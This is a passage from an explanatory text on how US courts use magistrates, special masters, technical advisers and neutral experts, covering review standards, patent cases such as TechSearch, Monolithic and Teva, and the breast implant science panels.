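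The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Congress had required a de novo "determination" and had dropped earlier wording that would have required a de novo hearing. The judge could therefore decide from the written record and give the magistrate's view whatever weight it deserved. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that nobody can decide afresh which of two witnesses is lying without watching them testify. Justice Blackmun, who joined the majority, saw the judge as a backup who gave the defendant a second chance after one neutral person had already heard the witnesses.

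Blackmun's argument is reasonable, but the second chance is weaker than it looks. The majority thought a judge was unlikely to reject a magistrate's decisive finding about a witness without hearing that witness, and said that doing so could raise serious constitutional questions. A judge who has only the transcript can therefore safely agree with the magistrate but may have to hold a new hearing to disagree, so a busy judge has an obvious reason to agree.

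The U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Arn* (1985) concerned what happens when nobody objects to a magistrate's findings. An Ohio court had convicted a woman of killing her common-law husband, who had beaten her repeatedly. She asked a federal court to overturn the conviction because the trial judge had refused to admit expert testimony about battered wives. A magistrate recommended against her and warned in his report that she would lose her right to appeal if she did not object within ten days. Her lawyer obtained extra time but never filed an objection. The federal district judge reviewed the whole record anyway and ruled against her. The appeals court then refused to consider her case because she had not objected.

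The Supreme Court upheld that refusal by six votes to three. It found nothing in the statute that required a judge to review, under any standard, a point nobody had objected to. Objections let the judge concentrate on what the parties dispute. The majority also wanted to stop "sandbagging", in which a party keeps quiet before the trial judge and then raises the problem on appeal.

Justice Brennan thought a party who failed to object should lose only de novo review, because the judge still had a duty to decide whether the report was correct. Justice Stevens made a narrower point, which seems right on these facts. The trial judge had already decided the woman's claim, so nobody had held it back from him to raise on appeal, and an appeal would have added little work for the courts.

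The decision allowed appeals courts to adopt this kind of rule but did not require it, and at the time their rules differed. Some treated a failure to object as giving up only factual points. An appeals court can also excuse a missed objection in the interests of justice. The rule can apply to one claim at a time. In *Daniel Eric Salley v. United States of America*, the Fourth Circuit refused to review the one claim on which Salley had not properly objected but dealt separately with the others.

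The committee's notes to Rule 53 describe a similar approach for masters. If nobody asks the judge to act on a report, the judge may adopt or disregard it. The judge may also decide a fact afresh when no party has objected, but the rule does not require the judge to look for mistakes.

Judges have a reason to be more careful with masters. The Court was comfortable with magistrates partly because trial judges appoint and can remove them, so they remain under the court's authority. Full-time magistrates also have protected salaries, while masters work from case to case.

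### Experts who testify and advisers who do not

The parties can check a court-appointed expert more directly than they can check a master, because they can question the expert under oath before and during the trial. A lawyer might ask an epidemiologist how much a risk estimate would change without one large study, and keep asking until the answer is clear. With a master, the parties usually have to rely on the master's report and the record.

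The expert's findings don't need a special standard of review, because the expert hasn't decided anything. The judge or jury can believe all of the testimony, some of it or none. The drawback is that nobody has to rule on the findings one by one, so a jury may accept a mistaken estimate without ever revealing that it did.

A technical adviser may leave the parties nothing to check, because the affidavit that *Reilly* calls for covers only whether the adviser kept to the job description. An adviser who wrongly tells a judge that a standard statistical method is unreliable can still truthfully swear to having done the assigned job. The parties will learn of the mistake only if the judge repeats it. If the judge first does so in the final opinion, the loser's main remedy is an appeal. Later decisions, including the patent case *TechSearch*, have added safeguards.

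In a draft of its notes, reproduced by Levi, the committee that revised Rule 53 told judges to take particular care in defining the powers of a master appointed to advise them, and even greater care if they appoint an adviser outside Rule 53. The committee cut the passage from the final notes.

### A report with 200 findings

Suppose a master reports on the accounts of a failed joint venture and makes 200 findings, of which 10 are wrong. All numbers in this example are assumed. The parties object to 20 findings, including 8 of the wrong ones, and nobody reviews the other 180. The judge reviews the 20, corrects 90% of the errors among them, and leaves the correct findings unchanged.

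The parties catch 8 of the 10 errors, and the judge corrects 90% of those, or 7.2 on average. About 2.8 errors remain: 0.8 that the judge reviewed and missed, and 2 that nobody raised. The judge has removed almost three quarters of the errors by reviewing a tenth of the findings.

| Assumption | Wrong findings objected to | Corrected, on average | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
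| The judge corrects every error he or she reviews | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| The parties object to all 10 errors | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The parties stay silent about 3 of the 8 errors | 5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| All 8 errors come from one mistake that nobody notices | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With these numbers, better objections help more than a better judge. A perfect judge would still leave the 2 errors that nobody raised.

A judge who reviewed all 200 findings with the same care would leave only 1 of the original errors, but would do ten times the work and might end up with more errors overall. If the judge wrongly changes 2% of the correct findings he or she reviews, reviewing the 20 disputed findings adds about 0.2 errors, for a total of about 3. Reviewing all 200 adds 3.8, for a total of 4.8. Judges probably change undisputed findings less often than this, but the risk is real when the master knows the subject better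 than the judge.

The parties might not object to an error that helps them both. For example, the master might record a sale in the wrong year, which lowers the tax both partners owe. The tax authority loses money but cannot object because it isn't a party. A judge who happened to read the sale contract could easily spot the error.

Random checks would catch some errors of this kind, but not many. Under the original assumptions, 2 errors remain among the 180 findings that nobody disputes. If the judge picks 20 of those findings at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the errors is only about 21%.

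Both sides might also miss an error because their accountants relied on the same faulty sales database. A random check would probably not catch this, even if the judge picked the right finding, because the master's figure would match the database. Somebody would have to compare the database with another source, such as the venture's bank records.

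## How do technical advisers and neutral experts work in patent cases?

A US patent suit usually raises four questions: what the patent covers, whether the accused product falls within it, whether the patent is valid, and how much the defendant owes. Judges get outside help with all four, but most often with what the patent covers. The answers to the other three questions depend on this, so a helper who influences it may influence the whole case.

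### Four questions and one short phrase

A patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what other people may not make, use or sell without permission. In claim construction, the judge decides what the disputed words in the claims mean, often after a "Markman hearing", named after a 1996 Supreme Court case. A product infringes only if it has every element of at least one claim, or an equivalent of each element it lacks. A patent is invalid if, for example, the invention would have been obvious to people skilled in the field. A judge can grant summary judgment if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

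The meaning of a two-word phrase can decide a patent case. Teva, which sells the multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, had a patent claim on a polymer with a "molecular weight" of 5 to 9 kilodaltons. A polymer sample contains chains of different sizes, and chemists can summarize their weight in several ways. The law firm Schwabe's *Precedential Patent Cases from the Federal Circuit in the Past Week* notes that the claim did not specify which measure to use.

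Take an invented sample of ten chains, in which six weigh 4 kilodaltons, three weigh 8 and one weighs 20.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Within 5 to 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak: the weight of the most common chain | Six of the ten chains weigh 4 | 4 | No |
| Number average: the ordinary mean | (6×4 + 3×8 + 1×20) ÷ 10 | 6.8 | Yes |
| Weight average: heavier chains count for more | (6×4² + 3×8² + 1×20²) ÷ 68 | 10.1 | No |

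A company selling this sample would infringe under only one of the three readings of the phrase. More laboratory work would not settle whether it infringes, because everyone could agree on all ten weights and still disagree about what the claim means.

Mistakes at this stage can waste a lot of work because the parties usually cannot appeal until the trial court has finished with the case. *District Judges and Patent Cases* (2007) found that the appeals court had to reverse or vacate the judgment in 81% of the cases in which trial judges had construed claims wrongly.

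Kesan and Ball (2009), in *A Study of the Role and Impact of Special Masters*, examined 116 patent cases that ended in 2005 and 2006 and whose dockets mentioned a special master. They found 85 in which a master had done identifiable work. Nearly all the masters were lawyers, mostly patent specialists. Kesan and Ball could identify the undergraduate subject of 37 masters, 34 of whom had studied a technical one. Claim construction was the masters' most common task, in 34 cases, followed by discovery in 27. Masters worked on infringement in ten cases, validity in seven, and fees or damages in two. They generally dealt with infringement and validity through motions for summary judgment, which some appeals courts do not let a master decide unless the parties consent.

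Technical advisers mostly help before trial, with claim construction and summary judgment. Court-appointed experts are less common, but Feldstein, Cyr and Horn (2018) found examples in claim construction, infringement, validity and damages. A Virginia judge appointed an expert because the parties' experts had become advocates who disagreed "in every particular". A Maryland judge refused to appoint one to say whether a product contained a "two-part guide", because the technology was simple enough for the parties' experts to explain.

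### *TechSearch* and the meaning of "emulation"

The leading patent decision on technical advisers is *TechSearch, L.L.C. v. Intel Corp.* (2002), from the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from trial courts across the country. The case concerned two types of microprocessor. A complex instruction set computer (CISC) has a large set of elaborate instructions built into the chip. A reduced instruction set computer (RISC) uses simpler instructions, so it needs less circuitry and power and runs each instruction faster.

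In the early 1990s, International Meta Systems tried to build a RISC chip that could run software written for other chips, including Intel's. It patented the method but never produced the chip commercially and went bankrupt. TechSearch bought the patent in the bankruptcy and sued Intel in 1998 over its P6 processors.

All the claims involved emulation, which the patent defined as one computer behaving identically to another with a different internal architecture. The patented chip had its own "native" instructions of a fixed length. To emulate another chip, it attached extra bits that redefined what a native instruction did.

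TechSearch argued that the P6 emulated earlier Intel processors because it could run their instructions. But Intel keeps the old instructions whenever it adds new ones, so they were part of the P6's own instruction set. The P6 also handled old and new instructions in the same format, without extra bits to redefine them. The trial judge concluded that no reasonable jury could find that the P6 performed emulation as the patent required.

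The judge issued the claim construction on November 1, 1999. Eight days later, the judge told the parties that the case also needed a technical adviser, Dr. Hearn, to help with the evidence on pretrial motions and at trial. The order held Hearn to the limits in *Reilly* and also barred him from contacting the parties or witnesses. The judge promised to identify any unusual outside material he relied on. Hearn was to sign an affidavit before starting and another at the end, swearing that he had followed the order. The judge granted summary judgment to Intel on January 31, 2000.

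On appeal, TechSearch argued that the judge had let Hearn resolve disputed facts. It suspected him of running his own experiments because he had bought computer equipment and software and had billed for "research" and telephone calls. It wanted to question him under oath, and pointed out that he had never filed the final affidavit.

The Federal Circuit rejected all of this. As in *Reilly*, the right to question an expert under Rule 706 did not apply, and the judges did not think the bills showed that Hearn had done experiments. They did not consider the missing affidavit serious enough to reverse the judgment. But they set out minimum safeguards for future cases. A trial judge must choose a neutral adviser through a fair and open procedure, and deal with any allegations of bias or lack of qualifications. The judge must define the adviser's duties, presumably in writing, guard against information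 from outside the record, and make clear what the adviser taught, perhaps through a report.

The last safeguard matters most to a party that suspects the adviser was wrong, but it was the weakest one in *TechSearch*. The opinion mentions no report or transcript of what Hearn told the judge. The court excused any shortcomings partly because the judge had appointed Hearn before the Ninth Circuit decision that the safeguards came from.

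Judge Timothy Dyk agreed with the result but worried that judges might rely on advisers to settle disputed facts at summary judgment, when those facts should go to a jury. The appeals court reviews such rulings without deference, which in theory would correct the problem, but Dyk thought the trial judge's view still carries weight in practice. He believed Hearn might have influenced this judge's infringement analysis too much.

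Dyk therefore looked for grounds that did not depend on the adviser. Intel needed to show only that each claim had one element the P6 lacked. One claim required certain registers (small storage locations) to feed directly into the chip's arithmetic unit, and TechSearch did not dispute that the P6 had other registers in between. The other two claims required a decoder that combined signals. TechSearch pointed to a P6 component that only routed them, and its own expert had not said it worked as a decoder. Dyk could affirm on these points without deciding what counted as emulation. An appeals judge won't always have this option. If Intel had lost, for example, the judgment would have depended on every element of at least one claim.

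### A lone dissent becomes the standard

The safeguards in *TechSearch* come from the Ninth Circuit's *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000). California required public school teachers to pass a test of basic reading, writing and mathematics. A group of minority educators argued that the test was discriminatory and that the state had not properly shown it to be relevant to their jobs. The trial judge appointed Stephen Klein, an expert on validating tests, as a technical adviser. Klein would read the experts' evidence, attend their testimony and talk privately with the judge. Like a law clerk, he would not answer questions from the parties.

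The educators objected that Klein had worked closely with one of the defendants, the state's teacher credentialing commission, and with the defense's key expert. The state also expressed some concern, because Klein's writings seemed to favor alternatives to this kind of test. The judge overruled the educators' objection and told them they could question Klein when he testified, but never called him and upheld the test.

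Ten of the eleven appeals judges found nothing wrong with the appointment. They knew little about what Klein had told the trial judge, but they assumed the judge had acted properly because there was no evidence otherwise. This standard is hard for the losing side to meet, since any evidence of impropriety would have come from private conversations.

Judge Tashima dissented on this point and took no position on the rest of the case. He agreed that the trial judge could appoint an adviser and that the subject was difficult enough to justify one. But he objected that the trial judge had not properly addressed the claims of bias, and that nobody could tell whether Klein had only explained terms or had told the judge that the test was valid. Tashima would have sent the case back for findings on both issues. He proposed five minimum requirements, which the Federal Circuit later condensed into the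 *TechSearch* list.

Tashima also criticized the comparison with a law clerk, because judges can recognize bad legal advice but are "ill-equipped" to filter out bad technical advice. If the parties could read the technical adviser's advice, their experts could look for mistakes, although the judge would be no better at finding them.

The majority had declined to fault a trial judge for not following Tashima's list, without deciding whether the list was right. In *TechSearch*, the Federal Circuit had to predict what the Ninth Circuit would require, because the rules on technical advisers are not specific to patent law. It concluded that the majority had implicitly accepted the need for some safeguards, and it adopted the ones in Tashima's dissent.

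### A neutral expert in front of a jury

The main decision on court-appointed experts in patent trials is the Federal Circuit's *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2 Micro International Ltd* (2009). O2 Micro had a patent on a circuit that converts a laptop battery's direct current into the high-voltage alternating current needed by the screen's fluorescent lights. Monolithic, a competitor, asked a court in California to declare the patent invalid and not infringed.

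The trial judge, Claudia Wilken, found the technology extremely hard to understand and thought it was foolish to expect jurors to do better. She compared a patent trial to a jousting contest between champions. She proposed a neutral expert, and O2 Micro objected. After some disagreement, the parties settled on Enrico Santi, an engineer, who had 35 days to prepare. He spent more than 75 hours on his analysis, wrote a 27-page report, and was available for depositions before testifying at the trial in 2007.

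Wilken told the jurors that Santi was independent, but that they should not give his opinion any extra weight for that reason. His testimony largely supported Monolithic. The jury agreed with him on some points and departed from him on others:

| Question | Santi's opinion | Jury's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Which claims in dispute were obvious, and so invalid? | Only claim 12 | All of them |
| Which claims did Monolithic infringe by using an equivalent? | Only claim 12 | Claims 12 and 14 |

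O2 Micro argued that the appointment had in effect taken away its right to a jury. The Federal Circuit disagreed, citing the differences between Santi's opinions and the verdict. Those differences show that the jurors did not simply copy his answers, but not how much his neutral status affected them, and they still found for the side he mostly supported. According to *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2 Micro Int'l Ltd*, a page by Perkins Coie, the law firm that defended Monolithic, a jury in a separate case had found one of Monolithic's customers liable for infringing the same patent. The two juries heard different cases, so it is unclear whether Santi's involvement explains the different outcomes.

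The appeals judges wrote that appointing an independent expert and telling the jury about it "trouble this court to some extent", and that courts and commentators thought judges should use the power only in rare and compelling circumstances. Anderson (2009), in *Case Upheld, Though Judge Called Own Expert Witness*, reported that O2 Micro's lawyer called the decision a direct incursion on the right to a jury trial. Calkins, Lange and Flores LaBoy (2009), in *Court-Appointed Experts in Patent Infringement Cases*, thought the court had left the question of undue influence on juries somewhat unresolved.

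In *Federal Circuit Allows But Discourages Court-Appointed Experts*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a law professor who favors these appointments argued that the court had been too discouraging, since Rule 706 does not mention rare or compelling circumstances. The court had cited only one trial court opinion and one treatise for the idea that appointments should be limited to such circumstances, while many evidence scholars had argued for over a century that courts should make more of them. The criticism is fair as a reading of the rule, but it does not answer the concern that jurors may find it easier to trust the neutral witness than to follow the engineering.

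Wilken considered appointing Santi again in a related Northern District of California case between the companies, *Monolithic Power Systems, Inc. v. O2Micro International Limited*. O2Micro objected that he had taken part in the earlier case and had been in contact with people working for Monolithic. It suggested Seth Sanders, a professor at Berkeley, in case the judge insisted on an expert. Wilken appointed Sanders in May 2009.

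### *Altai*: when the judge finds the facts

A judge sitting without a jury can question a neutral expert and then explain in an opinion how the answers affected the result. This happened in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case that the Second Circuit decided in 1992. Computer Associates sold a job-scheduling program with a component called ADAPTER, which let it run on different operating systems. An employee who moved to Altai took ADAPTER's source code and used it to write about 30% of an Altai program, OSCAR 3.4. When Altai learned of this from the lawsuit, it had other programmers rewrite the copied parts without access to ADAPTER, producing OSCAR 3.5.

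The copying in version 3.4 was clear, and Altai accepted the damages for it. It was much harder to decide whether version 3.5 was still too similar, because copyright can protect more than the literal text of a program but does not protect its ideas or methods. The trial judge, George Pratt, appointed Randall Davis, a computer scientist at MIT, as the court's expert. Davis wrote a report and testified.

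The Second Circuit set out a three-step test. A court first breaks the original program into levels, from its general purpose down to its individual instructions. It then removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as parts that efficiency or the operating system requires. Finally, it compares what is left with the accused program. Under this test, little of importance in OSCAR 3.5 resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, because the code was new and the operating systems largely determined which services both programs had to provide.

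Computer Associates complained that Pratt had relied too much on Davis. The appeals court replied that Davis had helped Pratt understand the technology, but Pratt had still decided the facts himself. The court also relaxed the usual copyright rule that the final comparison should reflect an ordinary person's reaction, since most people cannot tell whether two pieces of source code are alike. Computer Associates had more material for its appeal than TechSearch did, because it had Davis's report and testimony as well as Pratt's opinion.

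### The same advisers in case after case

The *TechSearch* safeguards rest on the assumption that judges will appoint advisers only in exceptional cases. Judge Alan Albright, who joined the federal court in Waco, Texas, in September 2018, appointed them far more often. He was the only district judge in the Waco division, so patent owners could choose him by filing there. According to Patent Progress (2021), his court had more than a quarter of all US patent cases by 2021. One of his technical advisers earned more than $700,000 in the first half of that year.

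Patent Progress is an advocacy site, and it used the figure to argue that Albright had attracted more cases than he could handle. An adviser who gets this much work from one judge has a financial reason to keep that judge satisfied, though a large bill doesn't mean the advice was bad. Parties who expect to appear before the judge again may also hesitate to object to an adviser the judge favors.

Advisers in Waco also did more than explain jargon. In the Western District of Texas' *Order Appointing Technical Advisor*, Albright appointed Joshua Yi, whose contact address was at a patent law practice, to Epistar's suit against the retailer Lowe's. Yi was to help with technical issues and advise the court on its preliminary and final claim constructions. Claim construction is ultimately a question of law, and under *Reilly* an adviser may not brief a judge on the law. An adviser who explains how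 engineers use a term is clearly within that limit, but it is less clear that one who recommends what the term should mean in the patent is.

Reappointing an adviser lets a judge learn how reliable that person is, and an adviser who already knows a technology needs less time to prepare. However, a misunderstanding can carry over from one case to the next. IP Litigator (2003) warned that advisers make claim construction better informed but less predictable, because lawyers cannot know whether or how a judge will use one. Repeated appointments might make a judge's use of advisers easier to predict, but mostly for lawyers who regularly appear in that court.

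In the main response to the concentration of patent cases in Waco, the district's chief judge ordered on July 25, 2022 that new patent cases filed there go at random to one of 12 judges (Goodwin, 2022). Patent owners could no longer count on getting Albright or the advisers he preferred. The order did not limit how often a judge could appoint the same adviser.

### Masters' constructions on appeal

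Higher courts have reviewed few of the claim constructions that masters recommend. Of the 34 cases in which a master worked on claim construction, Kesan and Ball found only one where the Federal Circuit reviewed the resulting ruling, which it held partly wrong. In patent cases lasting more than 1,000 days, with or without a master, the court reviewed claim construction in 5% and found at least a partial error in 54% of those. One reviewed case is too few to show whether masters do better or worse.

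The low number of appeals is also weak evidence that the constructions were right. A patent special master writing for the Federal Bar Association (2015) reported that all his cases had settled after the claim construction hearing or after the court adopted his report. He presented this as a benefit because the parties avoided the cost of a trial. But parties will also settle after a wrong construction if they expect the trial judge to keep it.

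In *Absolute Software v. Stealth Signal* (2011), the Federal Circuit upheld a master's interpretation of a patent but disagreed with the reasoning behind it. Both companies had patents on software for tracking stolen laptops. One patent repeatedly called a particular design "the present invention", and the master concluded that this wording limited the whole patent to that design. The appeals court rejected this argument but found enough support for the interpretation elsewhere in the patent, according to Willamette Law Online's *Absolute Software, Inc. and Absolute Software Corporation v. Stealth Signal, Inc* (2011). The court also held that a party who had not objected to the master's interpretation in time had given up the point, according to Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* (2011).

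The Federal Circuit can also uphold a master's construction while rejecting the judge's own. *University of Pittsburgh v. Varian Medical Systems, Inc.* (2014) concerned equipment that turns a radiation beam on and off as a patient breathes, to spare healthy tissue. Varian argued that the patented method of detecting movement had thirty steps. The master found only two, which were identifying a marker on the patient in the camera image and tracking it. Varian objected and proposed four steps, but the judge adopted the master's version. The Federal Circuit upheld it, although Judge Dyk dissented in part and called the construction plainly incorrect.

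The parties found an ambiguity in one claim only when they applied it to Varian's products, after the master had finished construing it and issued a report. The claim described the tracking equipment as "adapted for use" with a beam generator, and the parties disagreed about whether the generator was part of the invention. The trial judge decided that it was, so the university could collect royalties on sales of entire radiotherapy machines. The Federal Circuit reversed that decision because equipment can be suitable for use with a generator without including one, and it threw out part of a judgment worth about $101 million.

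A judge can sometimes follow a master's work closely without repeating it. In a 2021 case brought by Tecnomatic in the Eastern District of Michigan, the judge observed the master's claim construction hearing. The master later gave the parties a draft report for comment. They objected to the construction of only one term in the final report. The judge reviewed that term afresh, then adopted the whole report.

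Until 2015, the Federal Circuit reviewed every part of a claim construction without deference. Proskauer's *SCOTUS Brings More Certainty to District Court Claim Constructions* (2015) notes that it could set aside a construction even when the trial judge had supported it with detailed factual findings. The Supreme Court changed this in *Teva v. Sandoz*. Sandoz, which wanted to sell a generic version of Copaxone, argued that the term "molecular weight" was too ambiguous for the patent claim to be valid. The trial judge accepted expert testimony that a skilled person would take it to mean the peak measure. The Federal Circuit disagreed and gave the judge's factual findings no deference.

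The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the meaning of a patent claim is ultimately a legal question, which appeals courts decide afresh. But if the trial judge settled a factual dispute using evidence from outside the patent and its application file, such as testimony about how chemists use a term, the appeals court reviews that finding only for clear error.

The change affects the three kinds of helper differently. If a master construes a term from the patent's text alone and the judge agrees, the Federal Circuit reviews the construction without deference. If the master hears chemists testify and the judge adopts the master's finding about what chemists mean by a term, the Federal Circuit gives that finding some deference. A court-appointed expert's testimony can also support a finding that receives deference. A technical adviser gives no evidence, so the judge must find support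 for the same point elsewhere in the record.

When the case returned to the Federal Circuit in 2015, the court again held Teva's patent claim invalid despite this protection, with one judge dissenting. The majority accepted the trial judge's factual findings but held that they did not settle what the claim meant. In applications for related patents, Teva's side had told the patent office once that "molecular weight" meant the weight average, and another time that it meant the peak.

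## How did two science panels divide the breast implant question?

In the 1990s two federal judges divided the same medical question among specialists. Both needed to know whether silicone gel breast implants cause systemic disease, meaning disease that affects the body as a whole. Judge Robert Jones in Oregon had about 70 cases and appointed technical advisers. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was handling about 27,000 cases in the national multidistrict litigation (MDL-926), used court-appointed experts, who had to testify.

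The women who sued had a theory with several steps. Silicone escaped when an implant ruptured or when tiny droplets seeped through its shell. The silicone then spread through the body and broke down into more reactive substances. These triggered an immune attack on the woman's own tissue, which caused symptoms such as joint pain, rashes and poor concentration.

No single specialist could assess all of this. Chemists study how silicone breaks down, and immunologists and toxicologists study how the body reacts to it. Rheumatologists treat diseases of the joints and connective tissue. Epidemiologists compare how often people with and without an exposure become ill. Epidemiology was especially important in the dispute because a large enough difference in illness rates between women with and without implants could be evidence of harm even if nobody understood the mechanism.

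In *Neutral Science Panels*, Hooper, Cecil and Willging (2001) compared the two panels for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. They interviewed judges, experts and lawyers and attended several of Pointer's hearings.

| | *Hall v. Baxter* (Judge Jones) | MDL-926 (Judge Pointer) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the specialists | Technical advisers | Court-appointed experts under Rule 706 |
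| Fields | Epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology/toxicology, chemistry | Epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology, toxicology |
| Purpose | Help one judge decide which testimony to admit | Produce testimony on general causation for trials around the country |
| Main product | Four separate reports | Videotaped testimony, based on a joint report |
| Time | About four months | About three years |
| Cost | About $76,000 | About $940,000, plus nearly $1.2 million for the experts' own lawyers |
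| Who paid | The parties | The federal courts paid about $734,000 and the parties paid the rest |

Pointer's process also cost about $165,000 for video editing by the end of 2000, bringing the total to almost $2.3 million. That is about $84 for each of the 27,000 cases, compared with more than $1,000 a case in Oregon. A national panel was therefore good value if other courts used its work.

### Four advisers in Oregon

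The implant makers filed 25 motions asking Judge Jones to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on causation under the *Daubert* standards. He looked for technical advisers with the help of his first cousin Richard Jones, a biochemist and former acting president of the state's medical university. The cousin started with about 75 names. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had publicly endorsed a newspaper article that denied any link between implants and connective tissue disease, so he found one in Seattle. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, so the judge appointed a chemist shortly after the main hearing ended.

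That hearing took four days in August 1996 and covered one field at a time. The lawyers, the judge and the advisers all questioned the parties' experts. Jones allowed questions about the science but not about bias or research funding. Afterwards the plaintiffs asked for the protections of Rule 706, and Jones granted some of them. He gave the advisers written instructions, communicated with them on the record, and let the lawyers question them briefly about their reports.

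As Jones (1996), in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp*, sets out, he asked the advisers five questions about each expert's opinion. In slightly simpler words, they were:

1. Does the opinion rest on reasoning and methods that the expert's field generally accepts, or that qualify in some other way?
2. Does it rest on reliable data?
3. If epidemiological studies are missing or inconclusive, what other evidence could justify a conclusion about the cause, to a reasonable medical probability? Examples include animal studies, medical records and clinical experience.
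4. Do the methods and data support the expert's conclusions?
5. Do the data apply to the disease in these cases? For instance, are studies of typical diseases relevant to an atypical one?

The fourth question confused some of the advisers. Under *Daubert*, judges were supposed to focus on an expert's methods, not the conclusions, and one of the lawyers urged the advisers to do the same. But scientists do not separate the two as neatly, because a sound method can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. Jones came to agree and decided that he had to check every step of the reasoning, including the final step to the conclusion.

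The advisers worked separately and could not show each other their reports before submitting them. Mary Stenzel-Poore, the immunologist, accepted that silicone gel mixed with a foreign substance could strengthen immune reactions in rodents, but she thought it took a "leap of faith" to conclude that implants caused autoimmune disease in women. Robert Willkens, the rheumatologist, noted that the proposed new disease had no consistent physical signs and overlapped heavily with fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. He considered the disease a reasonable hypothesis, but researchers still had to test it against control groups.

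The chemist, Ronald McClard, wrote a report more favorable to the plaintiffs' experts than Hooper and colleagues suggest when they count him as a third adviser who found little support for them. Overall, he thought the plaintiffs' chemists had used valid methods, even where their conclusions were controversial. He found an "inexcusable blunder" in the reaction-rate equations of a master's thesis that the plaintiffs relied on, but he considered its data sound and usable with a corrected analysis. He was also scathing about a defense expert's suggestion that nitrogen on the thesis's samples came from the air, which he wrote would have been a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. But part of the plaintiffs' theory required silicone to turn into silica, a more reactive substance, and McClard knew of no study that clearly showed this.

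Merwyn Greenlick, the epidemiologist, disagreed most with the defense. David Goldsmith for the plaintiffs and a Dr. Ory for the companies had read the same 16 studies and reached different conclusions. Greenlick thought both had reasoned properly and that the court should accept their testimony. He added that judging what the epidemiology meant for the case required a "relatively complex integration" with the evidence from the other fields.

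### How Jones combined the reports

In December 1996 Jones excluded all the plaintiffs' evidence that implants cause systemic disease. He rejected Goldsmith's testimony despite Greenlick's advice, mainly because of a legal test based on relative risk. Relative risk is the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Under Oregon law the plaintiffs had to show that implants more likely than not caused their illness, and Jones took this to require a relative risk above 2.

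To see where the test comes from, suppose 100 out of 10,000 women without implants develop a disease. If the relative risk is 2, then 200 out of 10,000 women with implants develop it. Half of those cases would have happened anyway, so the chance that implants caused any given case is 50%. In general, this chance is (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk.

Only one of the 16 studies, led by Charles Hennekens, found a statistical link, with a relative risk of 1.24. In the example, that means 124 cases instead of 100. The implants would account for 24 of the 124, or about 19%, far below what the law required.

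Greenlick had warned against this use of the figure. A relative risk is an average over a population, and some women may face a much higher risk than others. Suppose that all 24 extra cases occur among the 1,000 women with some genetic susceptibility. Those women would have 34 cases instead of the 10 expected without implants, so their relative risk would be 3.4 and the chance that implants caused a given case among them would be about 71%. Jones answered that the plaintiffs' experts had not tried to show that these women differed from the women in the studies. That seems right on the evidence he had.

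He also had good reason to distrust a late change in Goldsmith's position. At the August hearing, Goldsmith put the chance that implants caused the atypical disease at less than 50%. After seeing a summary of a new study with a relative risk of 2.27, he said causation was more likely than not. The study was unpublished and included only three women with implants.

Jones then accepted Stenzel-Poore's criticisms and excluded the immunology evidence. He also excluded testimony from Shanna Swan, another of the plaintiffs' experts, that the existing epidemiological studies were invalid. He found her analysis unreliable, and added that it no longer helped the plaintiffs, because discrediting the studies would not prove that implants cause disease. He excluded most of the chemistry evidence for a similar reason. McClard had largely approved of the methods, but chemistry alone could not show that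 anyone had become ill.

Greenlick had described a different way to combine the findings. If inhaled silica raised the risk of atypical disease more than that of typical disease, and silicone behaved similarly in the body, then even a small increase in typical disease would be a reason to suspect a larger increase in atypical disease. No adviser was assigned to test this argument across all four fields. Judge Jones did check one important step in the argument when he used McClard's report to reject the comparison with silica, and that probably justifies the result. But Jones, who had no significant scientific training in any of these fields, had to do the integration that Greenlick had called complex.

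Jones postponed the effect of his ruling until the national panel reported, although he said he was unlikely to change his mind without compelling new science. The cases later settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

### Choosing and instructing the national panel

Pointer rejected a national panel in 1994, when one of the companies proposed it, because he expected it to be expensive and the science to move too fast. In 1996 the plaintiffs' lead lawyers asked for one. Jones and two judges in New York were looking for their own experts, and the lead lawyers feared that the companies would overwhelm local lawyers in many separate courts. One lead lawyer told Hooper and colleagues that a national panel was the plaintiffs' last chance of getting jury trials. The companies now opposed the panel, mainly because they thought a judge in charge of pretrial work had no power to arrange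 testimony for trials. Pointer replied that judges supervise much pretrial work, such as depositions, because the parties may need it at trial.

A six-member selection panel talked to hundreds of scientists over six months. It ruled out anyone who had done research on breast implants, as well as Jones's advisers, because they had already taken a position. It spent about half of its time on conflicts of interest. One candidate denied any conflicts by telephone, then revealed having received a five-figure fee to testify for a defendant six months earlier, and declined to sign the written form. The four scientists Pointer eventually appointed knew their fields well but had to learn the implant research from scratch.

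Pointer's written instructions had three parts:

- **The issue.** To what extent, and with what limitations, do existing studies and observations give a "reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that silicone gel implants cause or worsen certain conditions?
- **The conditions.** These were classic connective tissue diseases such as lupus, atypical forms of those diseases, and problems with the immune system.
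- **Contrary opinions.** Could other qualified people in the same field legitimately disagree with the expert's answer?

The third part was useful because a court does not need scientists to be unanimous before it lets a jury hear an opinion. Experts who give only their own view may leave out a respectable minority view. In Oregon, Greenlick had supplied this information by saying that both epidemiologists had reasoned properly. Some defense lawyers thought Pointer's version was unclear and pushed the experts to criticize colleagues in a way they normally would not.

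For the first part, Pointer told the experts to use their own fields' standards of proof. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that scientists demand more certainty than civil courts do, and Greenlick had made the same point in his report to Jones. Epidemiologists usually accept a link only if chance alone would produce such a result less than five times in 100, which Greenlick compared to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. So an expert could privately think a link more likely than not and still report that it lacked a scientific basis. The difference in standards would have mattered a great deal if the evidence had been close.

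### Four chapters and one conclusion

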